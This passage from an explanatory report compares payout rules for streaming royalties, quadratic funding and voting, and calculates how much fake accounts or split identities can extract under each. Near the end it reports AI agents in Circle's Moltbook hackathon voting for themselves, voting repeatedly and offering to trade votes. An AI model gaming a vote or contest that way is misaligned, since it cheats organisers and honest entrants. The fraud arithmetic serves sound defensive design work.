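To see why, suppose no creator may earn more than twice as much per play as another. A fraudster adds one account to the 10,000 real ones and has it play the fraudster's own work as many times as all the real accounts together play other creators' work. The other creators then have half the plays and earn at most twice the fraudster's rate, so the fraudster gets at least a third of the pot, about $23,300, for a $10 fee. With a limit of 100 to one, the fraudster would still get at least $693.

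No real account can play that much. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero put the maximum at 89,280 plays a month, since a play must last about 30 seconds to count. But Smith's accounts didn't need nearly that many. An account with 32 times the average number of plays would still collect about $112 under the two-to-one limit.

Since some inequality is unavoidable, Ghosh and colleagues measured how much each fraud-proof rule produces, using real listening data from about 583,000 users, 439,000 artists and 27 billion plays. For each rule, they compared the pay per play of the 100 best-paid and 100 worst-paid artists with what they would get under pro-rata.

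ScaledUserProp came closest to equal pay per play, especially when the service kept a substantial cut. The equal split did worst. The artists with the highest pay per play tended to attract infrequent listeners, while the lowest-paid had more dedicated fans. ScaledUserProp helps the lowest-paid artists because a heavy listener's play is worth more than under the user-centric rule, by about 43 percent if creators get 70 percent of fees.

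ScaledUserProp sharply reduced the pay per play of the top 100 even when creators received more than 90 percent of fees, but it raised that of the bottom 100 only gradually as the creators' percentage fell. In simulated data with 10,000 users and 1,000 artists, the gaps in pay per play were much smaller, partly because the simulated artists did not attract different kinds of listeners. These tests measured pay gaps in ordinary listening, not fraud.

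Judging rules by whether they give equal pay per play favours those that resemble pro-rata, because equal pay per play is the principle behind pro-rata. Someone who thinks each subscriber's money should go to the creators that subscriber plays would not see the differences in pay per play under the user-centric rule as unfair.

### Yu's defence of pro-rata

Yu objects that the fraud test allows a fake account to make unlimited plays, when operators can catch the most extreme ones. In Yu's model, artists choose how many fake accounts to buy, and each account makes as many plays as the operator fails to detect. Let *L* be that number divided by the average for a real user. Let *x* be the fraud premium, which is

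*x = (cost of a fake account − creators' part of its fee) ÷ creators' part of its fee*.

Honesty is the best choice for every artist, whatever the others do, exactly when

*L ≤ 1 + x/(1 − d)*,

where *d* is the smallest artist's share of real plays. On a large service *d* is close to zero. If a fake account costs only its $10 fee and creators get $7 of that, *x* is 0.43, so pro-rata is safe as long as no fake account gets away with more than 1.43 times the average number of plays. That makes sense, because a real user's plays earn $7 on average and 1.43 times $7 is $10.

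Smith's accounts were far above this threshold. The average Deezer listener plays 600 tracks a month, according to RouteNote's *Deezer's CEO reveals new dimension to royalty changes*. Smith's accounts averaged about 32 times that number. Services evidently missed enough of those plays for the scheme to last for years.

Above the threshold, Yu finds a single equilibrium in which the artists with the fewest real listeners cheat. Each buys enough plays to reach the same total as the other cheats. Their fraud still has a ceiling, because every fake play makes all plays worth less. Total plays can never exceed

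*(L − 1)/x*

times real plays. Yu calls this reassuring and suggests that tests which allow unlimited manipulation may be too strict.

The table below gives less reassuring results. It applies Yu's ceiling to the service with 10,000 real users, assuming that fake accounts cost $10 each.

| Plays per fake account, relative to a real user | Ceiling on total plays, relative to real plays | Fake accounts at the ceiling | Left for real plays |
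|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 1 | 0 | $70,000 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 6,667 | $50,000 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 16,667 | $20,000 |
| 20 | 44.3 | 21,667 | $5,000 |
| 32 | 72.3 | 22,292 | $3,125 |

Fraudsters stop adding accounts when a play earns no more than it costs to fake. If a $10 fake account plays as much as 20 real users, each real user's plays earn only 50 cents at that point, or $5,000 for 10,000 users. A musician with 1 percent of real listening would then earn $50 a month, down from $700.

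A few fraudsters are enough to get close. According to Yu's formula, ten cheats with no real listeners would push total plays to 40 times real plays. A lone cheat would profit most by using about 2,800 fake accounts, far more than the 500 in the earlier example. The cheat would make a profit of about $48,000 and leave $13,500 for everyone else.

Yu also argues that fraud can make the distribution fairer, in the sense that it raises the income of the lowest-paid artist. This is true in the model because the lowest-paid artists are the ones who cheat. This definition of fairness is strange for a shared pool, because an owner who uploads songs that nobody plays counts as a poor artist whose income has improved.

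In the model, a service can keep pro-rata if it keeps *L* low enough or makes fake accounts expensive enough. If each fake account plays 20 times the average, it would have to cost at least $140 a month, because its plays would earn that much if nobody else cheated.

### Caps and mixed rules

Deezer tries to keep *L* low by capping each user's contribution to the pool at 1,000 streams, according to its *Artist remuneration*. Under such a cap, if an account plays 2,000 tracks in a month, each play counts as half, according to the trade publication CMU (2025). At Smith's estimate of half a cent per play, one of his accounts, with 19,080 plays a month, would have earned $5 a month under this cap instead of $95.40.

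Whether that stops fraud depends on what a play is worth. If the average user plays 600 tracks a month and creators get $7 per user, a play is worth about 1.17 cents. A fake account that reaches the cap would then earn $11.67, which is $1.67 more than a $10 fee. That profit would disappear if fraudsters had at least $1.67 a month in other costs per account, or if Deezer lowered the cap to about 857 plays.

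A lower cap reduces what real enthusiasts can give their favourite artists. Music Business Worldwide's *Deezer's artist-centric model now has a new element dubbed user-centric* notes that 1,000 plays a month is only about 33 a day and asks whether that cap is already too low. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero note that the user-centric rule needs no cap, because multiplying all of a user's plays by the same number changes nobody's pay.

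Another option is to mix the rules. Yu suggests paying a fraction *s* of the money by pro-rata and the rest by user-centric. Honesty remains the best choice for everyone if

*s ≤ x/((L − 1)(1 − d))*.

If fake accounts can play twice as much as real ones, a service can safely divide up to 43 percent of the money pro-rata. If they can play 20 times as much, the limit is 2.3 percent, which is almost the same as a user-centric rule. With Deezer's cap and average number of plays, the limit would be 64 percent. A service that wants to keep much of pro-rata therefore needs a strict cap on plays per account.

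Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero describe a related compromise in which a user's influence is constant up to one number of plays, grows in proportion to plays up to a second number, and then stays flat. In their example the numbers are 20 and 60, so the heaviest users have three times the influence of the lightest. If most users are light, a fake account with the maximum influence could direct nearly $21 of revenue for a $10 fee. To withstand fraud, the compromise should give the heaviest user no more than about 1.43 times the average influence.

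### The case against user-centric payment

Artists whose fans listen to a lot of music earn less under the user-centric rule than under pro-rata, and some may leave. Suppose two subscribers each contribute $7 to the pool. One plays 1,800 tracks a month, including 600 by a star, and the other plays 200, none of them by the star. The star gets $4.20 under pro-rata and $2.33 under user-centric. If the star could make $3 by selling directly to the first subscriber, only pro-rata would keep the star on the service.

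*Revenue-Sharing Allocation Strategies for Two-Sided Media Platforms* (Alaei, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a subscription service where artists can sell directly to fans, and users can subscribe, buy from artists or do both. The paper finds that the service and its artists can both prefer pro-rata division, even though light listeners subsidise heavy ones under it.

Pro-rata is bad for small artists when the set of artists is fixed, according to *How Should Music Streaming Services Pay Artists?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. But if a star popular with heavy listeners would leave under the user-centric rule, that rule may not be sustainable. Niche artists can then gain from pro-rata, because people who subscribe for the star sometimes discover them. When the star appeals mainly to light listeners, the user-centric rule may be better.

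This is a serious objection for a service that competes for stars. It is weaker in a pool where creators have nowhere better to go, or where no single creator brings in many users. The model also assumes plays are real. A star who stays because of pro-rata may still lose money if fake accounts take half the revenue.

If a fan plays only one musician, that musician gets the same $7 for one play or a thousand. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that rules of this kind may do little to reward artists who get existing fans to listen more. A service that wants to reward time spent listening may therefore prefer ScaledUserProp, which raises a light user's contribution as plays increase.

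### What happened when services tried it

SoundCloud, a service popular with independent musicians, adopted user-centric payment in 2021 under the name fan-powered royalties. It predicted that independent artists could earn 25 percent more, according to MusicRadar's *SoundCloud introduces fan-powered royalties*. Two reports of the company's figures from a year later disagree. Music Week's *SoundCloud marks one year of user-centric royalties with Fan-Powered Friday* (2022) reports that independent artists earned 60 percent more on average, while Mixmag's *Warner Music Group become first major to adopt SoundCloud's 'fan-powered' royalties system* reports that 60 percent of 135,000 artists earned more.

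The second reading fits better with studies of which artists gained. The research firm MIDiA found that 56 percent of 118,000 SoundCloud artists would earn more than under pro-rata. Pro Musik, a German musicians' association, studied about 50,000 independent SoundCloud artists and put the figure at only 41.5 percent, as Music Business Worldwide reports in *User-centric*. About one artist in five could have doubled their income.

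Changing how revenue is divided redistributes money without adding any, so average gains for one group must come from elsewhere, such as artists outside the group or a larger pot. MIDiA Research's *Changing streaming's royalty model will unlock a new music economy* reports that more artists moved into higher income brackets, with a 10.2 percent increase in the number earning between $100 and $1,000. This shows where some of the money went, but it doesn't separate the effect of the rule from growth in SoundCloud's revenue.

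Research on other services also suggests that user-centric payment shifts revenue away from the biggest stars. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero cite a study of 3,326 listeners which estimated that switching to it would move nearly €170 million a year at Spotify, mostly from mainstream to niche genres. They also cite an analysis of 427 million plays on a French service, where user-centric payment reduced superstars' advantage.

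All of these results concern income, so a designer who wants user-centric payment because it resists fraud has to rely mainly on the arithmetic, which is simple enough to check.

### When real people play the flood

None of these rules stops AI-generated songs from taking a share of the revenue when real subscribers listen to them. If real subscribers spend a tenth of their listening on such songs, and those subscribers are typical, the songs get $7,000 of the $70,000 under either pro-rata or user-centric division. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately leave AI-generated music out of their analysis and consider only fake users.

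The choice of rule does matter when some listeners are unusual. Suppose each of 10,000 subscribers plays 600 ordinary tracks a month, and 1,000 of them also leave AI-generated background music running for another 5,000 plays each. Under the pro-rata rule, the background music accounts for 45 percent of plays and receives $31,818. Under the user-centric rule, it receives $6,250, because it is paid only from the fees of the people who played it.

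Light listeners can have the opposite effect. If a subscriber plays only 20 AI-generated sleep tracks in a month, those tracks earn $7 under the user-centric rule, but would earn 23 cents under pro-rata at an average of 600 plays per user. The owner of a huge catalogue might therefore earn more after a switch to user-centric payment if its tracks mostly reach people who seldom use the service.

Many of these plays result from the service's own choices. *Weighted Pro-Rata* (Gierens, 2026) attributes 40 percent of Spotify streams to playlists and other programmed listening. A programmed play pays as much as one that the listener sought out, so promoting some tracks reduces what all the others earn. Gierens proposes giving more weight to plays that listeners actively choose, which could raise the pay for those plays by up to 67 percent. The increase would reach that maximum if programmed plays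 were given no weight, because the other 60 percent would then share the whole pool.

This would direct less money to tracks that people hear only because they came up next. But it would be risky under pro-rata, because a bot can search for a song and press play as easily as it can follow a playlist. Applying the weights within each user's fee avoids that problem, because no account can then direct more money than it paid in. Tracks that people actively choose would still earn their full share, whether a person or an AI made them.

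### Free accounts

Even user-centric payment can reward fake accounts on a free tier funded by advertising, because the fraudster pays no fee. SoundCloud divides the advertising revenue from each listener among the artists that listener played. If a free account brings in $1 a month from advertisers and creators get 70 cents of it, a fraudster with 10,000 fake free accounts would collect $7,000 a month for little more than the cost of running them.

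The user-centric rule still partly protects other creators, because the $7,000 comes from advertisers who paid to reach fake listeners. Putting free and paid listening into one pro-rata pot would be much worse. If the 10,000 fake accounts each played as much as a real subscriber, they would add $7,000 to the $70,000 pot and take half of the total, or $38,500. A cap on plays would not help, because every account would behave like an average user.

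The same problem arises with free trials and with any discount that the payout formula ignores. Ghosh and colleagues leave services with free tiers to future work, but a few precautions follow from the arithmetic. The operator should keep subscription money separate from advertising money, divide only what each account brought in, and pay out advertising money only after advertisers have accepted the audience as real. A fake account that gets past the advertisers still makes a profit for its owner unless opening and running it costs more than the 70 cents a month it brings in.

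## Matching grants that grow with the number of donors

A fraud-proof subscription rule never lets an account direct more money than it paid in. The sponsor of a matching grant deliberately lets a small donor direct more money than they gave, because the donation is a sign that the project is useful to someone. Under quadratic funding, the best-known rule of this kind, the match grows with the number of donors, so an owner who can pose as 100 donors has a lot to gain.

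### Why the number of donors matters

Suppose each extra dollar spent on a piece of free software is worth 3 cents to each of its 100 users. The dollar does $3 worth of good, but no user would give a dollar to get 3 cents' worth back. Economists call this the free-rider problem. A sponsor who doubles every donation doesn't solve it, because the donor still gets only 6 cents' worth for each dollar.

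Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed a different formula. If a project's donors give *c₁*, *c₂* and so on up to *cₙ*, then

*total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + ... + √cₙ)²*.

The donations cover part of this total, and the sponsor's match covers the rest. A lone donor attracts no match, because squaring the square root of a donation gives the donation back. If 100 users give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, and squaring that sum gives the project $10,000, of which $9,900 is the match.

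At that point, one more cent from any user brings the project about a dollar. That dollar is worth 3 cents to the user, so giving more makes sense. Donations keep rising until another dollar for the project is worth only 1 cent to each user, or $1 to all of them together. Any further spending would cost more than it was worth to them.

Buterin and colleagues prove that the rule also reaches the best level of funding when users value a project differently. The proof assumes that donors care only about their own benefit and ignore what the match costs, and that the operator can "verifiably distinguish among and identify" them.

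### One owner, 100 donors

An owner who donates $100 to their own project under one name gets $100 back. If the owner splits the same $100 into $1 donations from 100 identities, the project receives $10,000. That is a profit of $9,900, so each identity would have to cost $99 to remove the gain.

Even that is enough only against an owner who starts with $100. Splitting a sum *T* among *k* identities turns it into *kT*, so $1,000 spread over 100 identities returns $100,000, a profit of $990 per identity. The owner could borrow the $1,000, since the donations come straight back. Buterin and colleagues warn that without fraud control the rule would become "a money pump for the first fraudster to come along".

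Real sponsors have fixed budgets. Gitcoin calculates each project's match under the formula, then scales all the matches so that they add up to the fund (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, 2025). Suppose a fund of $11,000 supports ten honest projects, each with 100 donors who give $1. The formula would award each project a match of $9,900, so the operator scales the matches down to a ninth and pays each project $1,100.

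Now an eleventh project arrives with 100 fake donors who also give $1 each. All eleven projects look the same, so each gets $1,000. An identity cost of $10 would stop this attack, but it would not stop one in which each fake donor gives $10. The attacker would then take half the fund, $5,500, and each honest project would get $550. The sponsor can never lose more than $11,000, but everything the attacker takes comes out of honest projects' matches.

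Scaling doesn't make small frauds unprofitable either. Buterin and colleagues say that a fraud needs at least 1/α identities to make money, where α is the scaling factor. That would be nine identities here, but their calculation leaves out the part of the donations that the project receives outside the quadratic term. With that part included, two identities are enough. Two fake donors who gave $50 each would produce a profit of about $11.

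### Limits on pairs and on projects

Buterin proposed a fix in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The quadratic match equals the sum of payments for every pair of donors to a project. Two donors who give *cᵢ* and *cⱼ* add *2√(cᵢcⱼ)* to the match. One hundred donors who give $1 each form 4,950 pairs, and at $2 per pair the match is $9,900, as before.

Pairwise-bounded matching multiplies each pair's payment by

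*M/(M + T)*,

where *M* is an amount that the operator chooses and *T* measures how much the two donors give to the same projects. To get *T*, the operator calculates *√(cᵢcⱼ)* for each project and adds up the results. The more two donors' gifts overlap, the smaller the fraction. However much they give, a pair can never earn more than *2M*, so *k* colluding donors can take at most *k(k − 1)M* before scaling.

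A simpler fix is to cap each project's share of the fund and distribute the excess among the other projects. The table shows what an attacker would collect from the $11,000 fund under each rule, with *M* set at $1 and the cap at 10 percent.

| Fake donors | Donated, then recovered | Plain quadratic | Pairwise-bounded | Plain with 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 giving $50,000 each | $100,000 | $5,528 | $0.44 | $1,100 |
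| 100 giving $1 each | $100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 giving $10 each | $1,000 | $5,500 | $1,692 | $1,100 |
| 1,000 giving 10 cents each | $100 | $5,525 | $7,120 | $1,100 |

Pairwise-bounded matching works very well against two rich conspirators and fairly well against 100 fake donors who give $10 each. It does nothing about 100 fake donors who give $1 each, because they look exactly like an honest project's donors. It makes attacks with 10-cent donations worse, because pairs who give 10 cents each lose only a small part of their matching payment, while honest pairs who give $1 each lose half. The rule protects against a few donors with a lot of money, but an operator of AI agents is more likely to spread a little money across many accounts.

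The rule also cuts the match for projects backed by real people with shared interests. Suppose 100 friends each give $1 to the same ten projects. Each project would earn $900 before scaling, compared with $4,950 for a project whose donors have nothing else in common. In the forum discussion, one participant objected that this penalises people who consistently support environmental projects. Buterin agreed that the rule discriminates against strong preferences but thought this was often good, since close-knit groups already have ways to raise money among themselves and need the match less.

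The cap limits the damage from one project, but an owner who gets five projects accepted could still take half the fund. Projects that reach the cap also receive the same amount even if their support differs widely. *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), by Giveth, the donation platform that ran the October 2025 round, reports that ten projects reached the cap of 10,000 USDC (a digital currency pegged to the dollar) per project. Its figures for the match per donor imply that one of the ten had about 604 donors and another about 29.

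### Discounting donors who give alike

Miller and colleagues designed a matching rule based on agreement between groups rather than between individuals. They call it connection-oriented quadratic funding, and Gitcoin calls it cluster matching or COCM. They started from the problem that the original formula overpays when donors care about one another, because a large circle of friends can give on behalf of a single member. They note that a fake donor is an extreme case, since it serves only its creator's interests.

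Applying the rule requires knowing which groups donors belong to. Gitcoin tried using public records of event attendance and club membership, but only about 20 percent of donors had any. It then tried grouping donors only if they had supported exactly the same projects. Fake donors could get around this by each making tiny gifts to a different set of other projects, so that each appeared to be in its own group.

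In the version that Gitcoin adopted, the donors to each project form a group. A donor who divides $2 equally between two projects belongs half to each group. To calculate a project's match, the operator goes through every pair of groups and leaves out donors who belong to both. For each group, the operator then adds up what the remaining members gave to the project, weighted by how strongly they belong to the group. The pair adds the square root of the product of the two sums to the match, which is zero unless remaining members of both groups gave to the project.

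Suppose each honest project still has 100 donors, but each donor also gives $1 to one other project. For any given project, 20 donors also support project A, 20 support B, and so on up to E. Groups A and B each have a sum of 20 donors × $1 × ½, or $10, so that pair adds √(10 × 10), or $10. The five groups form ten pairs, and the formula counts each pair twice, so the total is $200. The operator then scales every project's amount to fit the fund.

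One hundred fake donors who give only to their owner's project add nothing to its match. They all belong to the project's own group, and by definition nobody outside that group has given to the project, so one of the two sums is always zero. Under the published formula, a real donor who supports only one project also adds nothing to its match.

Fake donors can also split their money among projects. If each gives $1 to the owner's project and 1 cent to one of five others, the owner's project earns only about $4 before scaling, because the fakes barely belong to the other groups. If they give the others a full dollar instead, the owner's donors look as diverse as those of the honest projects, and the owner's project collects about $815 from the fund. The owner gives away $100 to the other projects, so the attack still makes a good profit if identities are cheap.

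An owner with six accepted projects can reproduce the honest pattern exactly without giving any money away. If the owner has 300 identities each give $1 to two of the six, the owner would receive $4,125 from the fund and get back the $600 in donations. Much of the protection therefore depends on how carefully the operator vets projects, and vetting is harder when an AI agent can write both the software and the application.

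Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) illustrates how communities that support a single project can receive less matching money. In the discussion below the results, one participant pointed out that ABI Ninja had raised $79.68 from 41 people and received a match of $5,298, while SuperUI had raised $250.45 from 79 people and received $356. Another project ranked fifth in its round by number of donors but 22nd by match, even though its team had recruited many people who were new to Gitcoin. Gitcoin replied that cluster matching favours projects whose donors also support others, and encouraged teams to ask their donors to spread their support, though anyone running fake donors could have them do the same.

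AI agents may also make real people's donations look alike. Giveth's *Causes QF Round Results & Wrap-up* (2025) describes a 2025 pilot in which people gave to a bundle of projects and an AI agent periodically distributed the money to the projects it rated most active and effective. If thousands of people let the same agent choose their projects, a rule that discounts similar donors could treat them as one cluster.

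### What Gitcoin's rounds showed

Gitcoin has published more about fake donors than any other matching programme in this literature. Its early measure was the "fraud tax", the amount by which payouts would change if suspected fake accounts no longer counted towards matching. Gitcoin (2022) put this at $33,014 in its ninth round, or 6.6 percent of the matching fund, and $14,350 in its tenth, or 2.1 percent. In round nine, Gitcoin had flagged more accounts than its reviewers could check, so it covered the cost itself and no project received less than expected.

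From round 11, Gitcoin's fraud team also estimated what share of all accounts were fake. Reviewers examined a random sample of accounts, and the team used their verdicts to make this estimate and to train a machine-learning model. The reviewers, the model and a set of fixed rules then flagged accounts, and donations from those accounts were no longer matched. The figures come from Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief*, except the flagged share for round 13, which is calculated from the brief's counts.

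| Round | Estimated share of fake accounts | Range | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.4% | 3.6–9.3% | 5.3% |
| 12 | 16.4% | 14.5–18.3% | 27.9% |
| 13 | 14.1% | 12.8–15.4% | 12% |
| 14 | 22.1% | 19.1–25.1% | 35.8% |

The estimates suggest that fake accounts became much more common, but the flags were unreliable. In round 14, Gitcoin flagged 16,073 accounts and estimated that only 9,916 were fake. Even if it caught all of those, more than 6,000 flagged accounts belonged to people whom its own reviewers would have accepted. Gitcoin partly blamed a cut in reviews from 12,000 to 3,000, which left the model relying too heavily on the fixed rules.

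Over-flagging also happened in round 12, even though the model was set to favour avoiding false accusations, according to *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12*. Gitcoin's reported fraud tax of $879,000 for round 14 is therefore a poor measure of theft. It includes matching funds that honest donors would have directed and leaves out those directed by any fake donors Gitcoin missed.

Many of the fake donors in round 14 gave from several accounts in the hope that projects would later hand out free tokens to their donors, a practice known as airdrop farming. Their donations affected matching in the same way as if they had been after the matching fund. A designer who calculated only what an attacker could earn from the pool would have missed these people, because they sought their reward elsewhere.

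Gitcoin changed its rules several times in response. It used pairwise-bounded matching by round seven and later gave more weight to donors who verified their identity in several ways. It introduced cluster matching in late 2023, and 32 of the 38 rounds on the platform between then and the study by Miller and colleagues used either cluster matching or a blend of it with the original formula.

Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed rounds. All eight thought cluster matching distributed money better, but four worried that it gave people less reason to take part. One complained that it penalised donors who had independently judged the same projects to be good. The interviews are useful evidence about whether people accept the rule, but they don't measure how much fraud it stopped. One co-author had worked part-time for Gitcoin.

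No quadratic funding rule can fully protect a matching pool using donation data alone, as Gitcoin acknowledged in its plan for a 2024 round, *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*. Gitcoin wrote that cluster matching has a large but incomplete effect on fake donors. From that round on, it combined cluster matching with a model that uses a donor's blockchain history to estimate whether the account belongs to a real person.

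By October 2025, donors had to pass such an identity check or hold enough other credentials, and only donations of at least $1 counted. The minimum adds little protection, because an attacker gets the dollar back. Giveth also looked for fake donors by hand, but found that removing them made no practical difference after cluster matching. This result is encouraging, but it covers only the fakes that Giveth recognised.

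The checks can exclude a lot of real support. Recon, a software project in the same round, ranked fifth by donations and 13th by number of donors, but 28th by matching funds. Giveth explained that only nine donations to Recon, worth about $150, were eligible, and that four of those came from people who had supported nothing else.

The number of donors also fell, from 28,190 in late 2024 to 9,991 in April 2025 and 1,286 that October, according to Giveth. It's hard to tell how much the rules contributed, because the number of projects fell from 496 to 64 over the same period and Giveth also blames donation fatigue and volatile markets. But a smaller round is easier to attack. With an average of about 48 donations per project, a few dozen fake ones that passed the checks could make a big difference to a project's match.

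Quadratic funding had become a small part of Gitcoin's work by then. Gitcoin's *GG24 Domains and Allocations* (2025) lists about $1.8 million in funding, of which $300,000 was for the two rounds that Giveth ran. Gitcoin (2025) then announced that it had closed what had been its main business unit. In July 2026 its founder, Kevin Owocki, wrote in *gtc retrospective* (2026) that Gitcoin would turn to funding local projects, while Giveth, Octant and Artizen continued with quadratic funding or similar rules. He blamed the decline mainly on investors moving their money into AI and on Gitcoin's mismanagement, rather than on fraud.

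### Real donors who are paid

Some attacks use real people. In the example with the $11,000 fund, an owner could recruit 100 strangers to give $1 each, refund the dollar and pay each stranger up to $10 without losing money. Identity checks can't stop this, because every donor is a separate person.

Buterin and colleagues argue that groups of donors who collude to collect matching funds tend to fall apart. They imagine 100 people who each put $1,000 into a project and share the proceeds, with matches scaled to a tenth of the full amount. Each makes a profit of $9,000. A member who secretly keeps the $1,000 makes $9,801, so everyone is tempted to do the same. When donors give equal amounts, keeping the money is more profitable whenever the operator scales matches to less than half of the full amount. An owner of 100 AI agents doesn't face this problem, because the agents don't keep the money.

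An organiser can also make sure real donors follow through by paying them only after they give, which is easy on a public blockchain because anyone can see the donation. *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants* reports that projects that promise donors free tokens do better in quadratic funding rounds. Gitcoin forbids such rewards, and in April 2025 it removed two projects from matching for offering them.

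Secrecy is a more direct defence against bribery. In one 2025 round, Gitcoin used an encrypted voting system called MACI, which keeps individual choices private but lets anyone verify the result. Gitcoin explains that bribery becomes impractical if people can't prove how they voted, because the briber can't tell who earned the payment. Secrecy doesn't stop someone who controls all the identities, because they don't need proof.

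Pairwise-bounded and cluster matching treat fake and paid donors the same way because they use only data on who gave to what. They reduce the match when donors' gifts overlap heavily, but miss donors told to vary their choices. Caps also apply to both kinds of donor. None of these fixes helps when a project persuades many people, honestly or not, that it deserves support. Buterin doubted that any rule could distinguish a useful project from one that had fooled its donors.

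### Matching every dollar equally

A sponsor could avoid the problem of split identities by dividing the fund in proportion to donations, because an owner's share would then be the same however many names they used. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) finds that when votes are weighted by token holdings, splitting those holdings gains nothing under proportional weights but makes quadratic voting more than 1,000 times cheaper to capture.

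However, proportional matching lets a project's owner profit without fake identities. If ten honest projects have raised $100 each and the owner gives $100 to their own eleventh project, they get the money back along with $1,000 of the $11,000 fund. If they gave $1,000, they would take $5,500 of the fund. Under the quadratic rule, 100 fake donors could take the same amounts, but a lone donor would get nothing. A sponsor who matches in proportion therefore has to make sure that donations don't return to the donor.

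Proportional matching also lets large donors decide where most of the money goes. One person who gives $1,000 attracts ten times the match of 100 people who give $1 each. It doesn't solve the free-rider problem either. Buterin and colleagues point out that it only changes how underfunded a widely used project is.

They also consider formulas between the two, which replace the square and square root with a smaller power and its matching root. With a power of 1.5, $100 spread over 100 identities would bring in $1,000 instead of $10,000. They conclude that such formulas give too little to projects with many small supporters and too much to those with a few large ones.

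Any rule that matches small donors more generously per dollar gives large donors a reason to pose as several small ones. New York City's campaign finance programme, as Buterin and colleagues describe it, matches the first $175 from each donor six to one. Someone who gives $1,750 under their own name therefore attracts a match of $1,050, but the same money split evenly across ten names would attract $10,500.

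## Votes and juries that decide who is paid

Voters can decide where a pool's money goes even if they contributed none of it. An owner who controls enough ballots may therefore collect the whole prize without risking a donation.

In February 2026 Circle, the company behind the digital currency USDC, let AI agents decide who would win $30,000. The agents submitted projects and voted on them on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Circle's *Altruist and Adversary* (2026) counts 204 submissions and 1,851 votes, including 499 for entries that broke the contest's rules. Some agents voted for themselves, voted repeatedly for the same project, or offered to trade votes. Circle thinks people may have been behind some of this.

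Circle's first USDC OpenClaw hackathon had no human judges. To be eligible, an agent had to vote for at least five other projects from the same account it used to submit its own, according to *Meet the Winners of Our First USDC OpenClaw Hackathon* (Circle, 2026). That rule got agents to take part, but it couldn't establish how many owners controlled the accounts.

### What one more identity buys

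With one vote per identity, the value of a fake vote depends on how votes turn into money. Suppose a $10,000 pool pays projects in proportion to their votes, and honest voters cast 1,000. One fake vote is then worth about $10. If the pool is winner-take-all instead, a project that is 50 votes behind can win the $10,000 with 51 fake votes, which makes each worth about $196. A cost of $20 per identity would make fake votes unprofitable in the proportional pool but not in the winner-take-all one.

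Averaged ratings are just as vulnerable to fake reviewers. If 20 honest reviewers give a project an average of 6 out of 10, ten fake reviewers who each give it a 10 raise the average to 7.3. A median moves less, because fake reviewers can't push it above the highest honest score until there are as many of them as honest reviewers.

Many online groups that manage money on a blockchain, called decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), give each token one vote. Splitting tokens across accounts therefore gains no extra votes, but anyone can buy influence. *Concave is the New Linear* notes that only about 5 percent of circulating tokens are typically used in a vote, so someone with slightly more than that could outvote everyone else who votes. An attacker can also borrow tokens instead of buying them. An operator can't reliably judge the danger from how evenly tokens are spread across accounts.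 Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues show in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* that if two owners have 10 tokens each and one splits them into accounts of 9 and 1, standard measures of inequality rise although neither owner's wealth has changed.

Quadratic voting is meant to limit the influence of wealth while letting people express how much they care. Casting *V* votes costs *V²* credits, so each additional vote costs more than the last. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. If voters keep buying until the next vote isn't worth its price, someone who cares twice as much as another voter will buy about twice as many votes.

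This works only if each voter has one identity. One identity needs 100 credits to cast ten votes, but an owner with ten identities can cast one vote from each for a total of 10 credits. The table shows how many votes an owner gets under each rule.

| Rule | 1 identity | 10 identities | 100 identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per identity | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Token-weighted, 100 tokens in total | 100 | 100 | 100 |
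| Quadratic, 100 credits in total | 10 | 32 | 100 |
| Quadratic, 100 free credits per identity | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Charging a fee for each account doesn't restore the protection. If a group counts votes as the square root of each account's token balance, and each extra account costs one token, the formula in *Concave is the New Linear* shows that an attacker with 10,000 tokens does best by opening 5,000 accounts with one token each. This gives the attacker 5,000 votes, compared with 100 from a single account holding all the tokens. Quadrupling the fee only halves the attacker's votes, to 2,500. A fee that rose with each account an owner opened could work, but the operator would have to know which accounts had the same owner.

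The paper reports a replay of ten recent votes at each of five DAOs. At Uniswap, matching the honest voters would have cost an average of $302.6 million under token weighting but only $74,900 under quadratic voting. If the attacker had kept the $74,900 in one account, it would have provided 0.38 percent of the votes needed. The replay assumes that honest holders don't split their tokens or turn out in greater numbers to stop an attack, but a stronger turnout would probably not close such a large gap.

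The paper suggests adding a second requirement to quadratic voting. One option is a token-weighted majority, so the Uniswap attacker would still need the $302.6 million. This would give the largest holders a veto, which quadratic voting was meant to avoid. Another option is support from a minimum number of verified people.

### If identities are free

Economists call a voting rule false-name-proof if no voter ever gains by casting extra votes. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies the false-name-proof rules that also treat all options alike and never make a voter better off staying at home. With two options, the best such rule picks the winner if the vote is unanimous and otherwise tosses a coin, even if the vote is 100 to 1.

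Suppose option A has one vote. A second vote for A can't raise its chances, because then the first voter would cast both. It also can't lower them, because then the second voter would not vote. The same is true of B, so a result of 100 to 1 must give the same odds as 1 to 1. A rule that treats both options alike must give each an even chance at 1 to 1.

With more than two options, the best rule draws two at random and applies the same test to them. If ten projects compete and every voter ranks the same one first, that project wins only if the operator draws it, which happens 20 percent of the time. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that no rule without randomness meets all of these conditions when voters may rank the options in any order.

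Such a rule is also easy to sabotage. One hostile ballot turns a guaranteed $10,000 award into a 50% chance of winning it, which costs the favourite $5,000 on average. Like the shrinking payouts for equal shares, the rule removes the reward for adding identities by making the pool nearly useless.

### If extra votes cost something

Even a small cost improves matters greatly. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, give each voter one free vote and charge for any more. Let *c* be the cost of an extra vote divided by what winning is worth to the voter. If both options have at least one vote, the best rule picks the leader with probability

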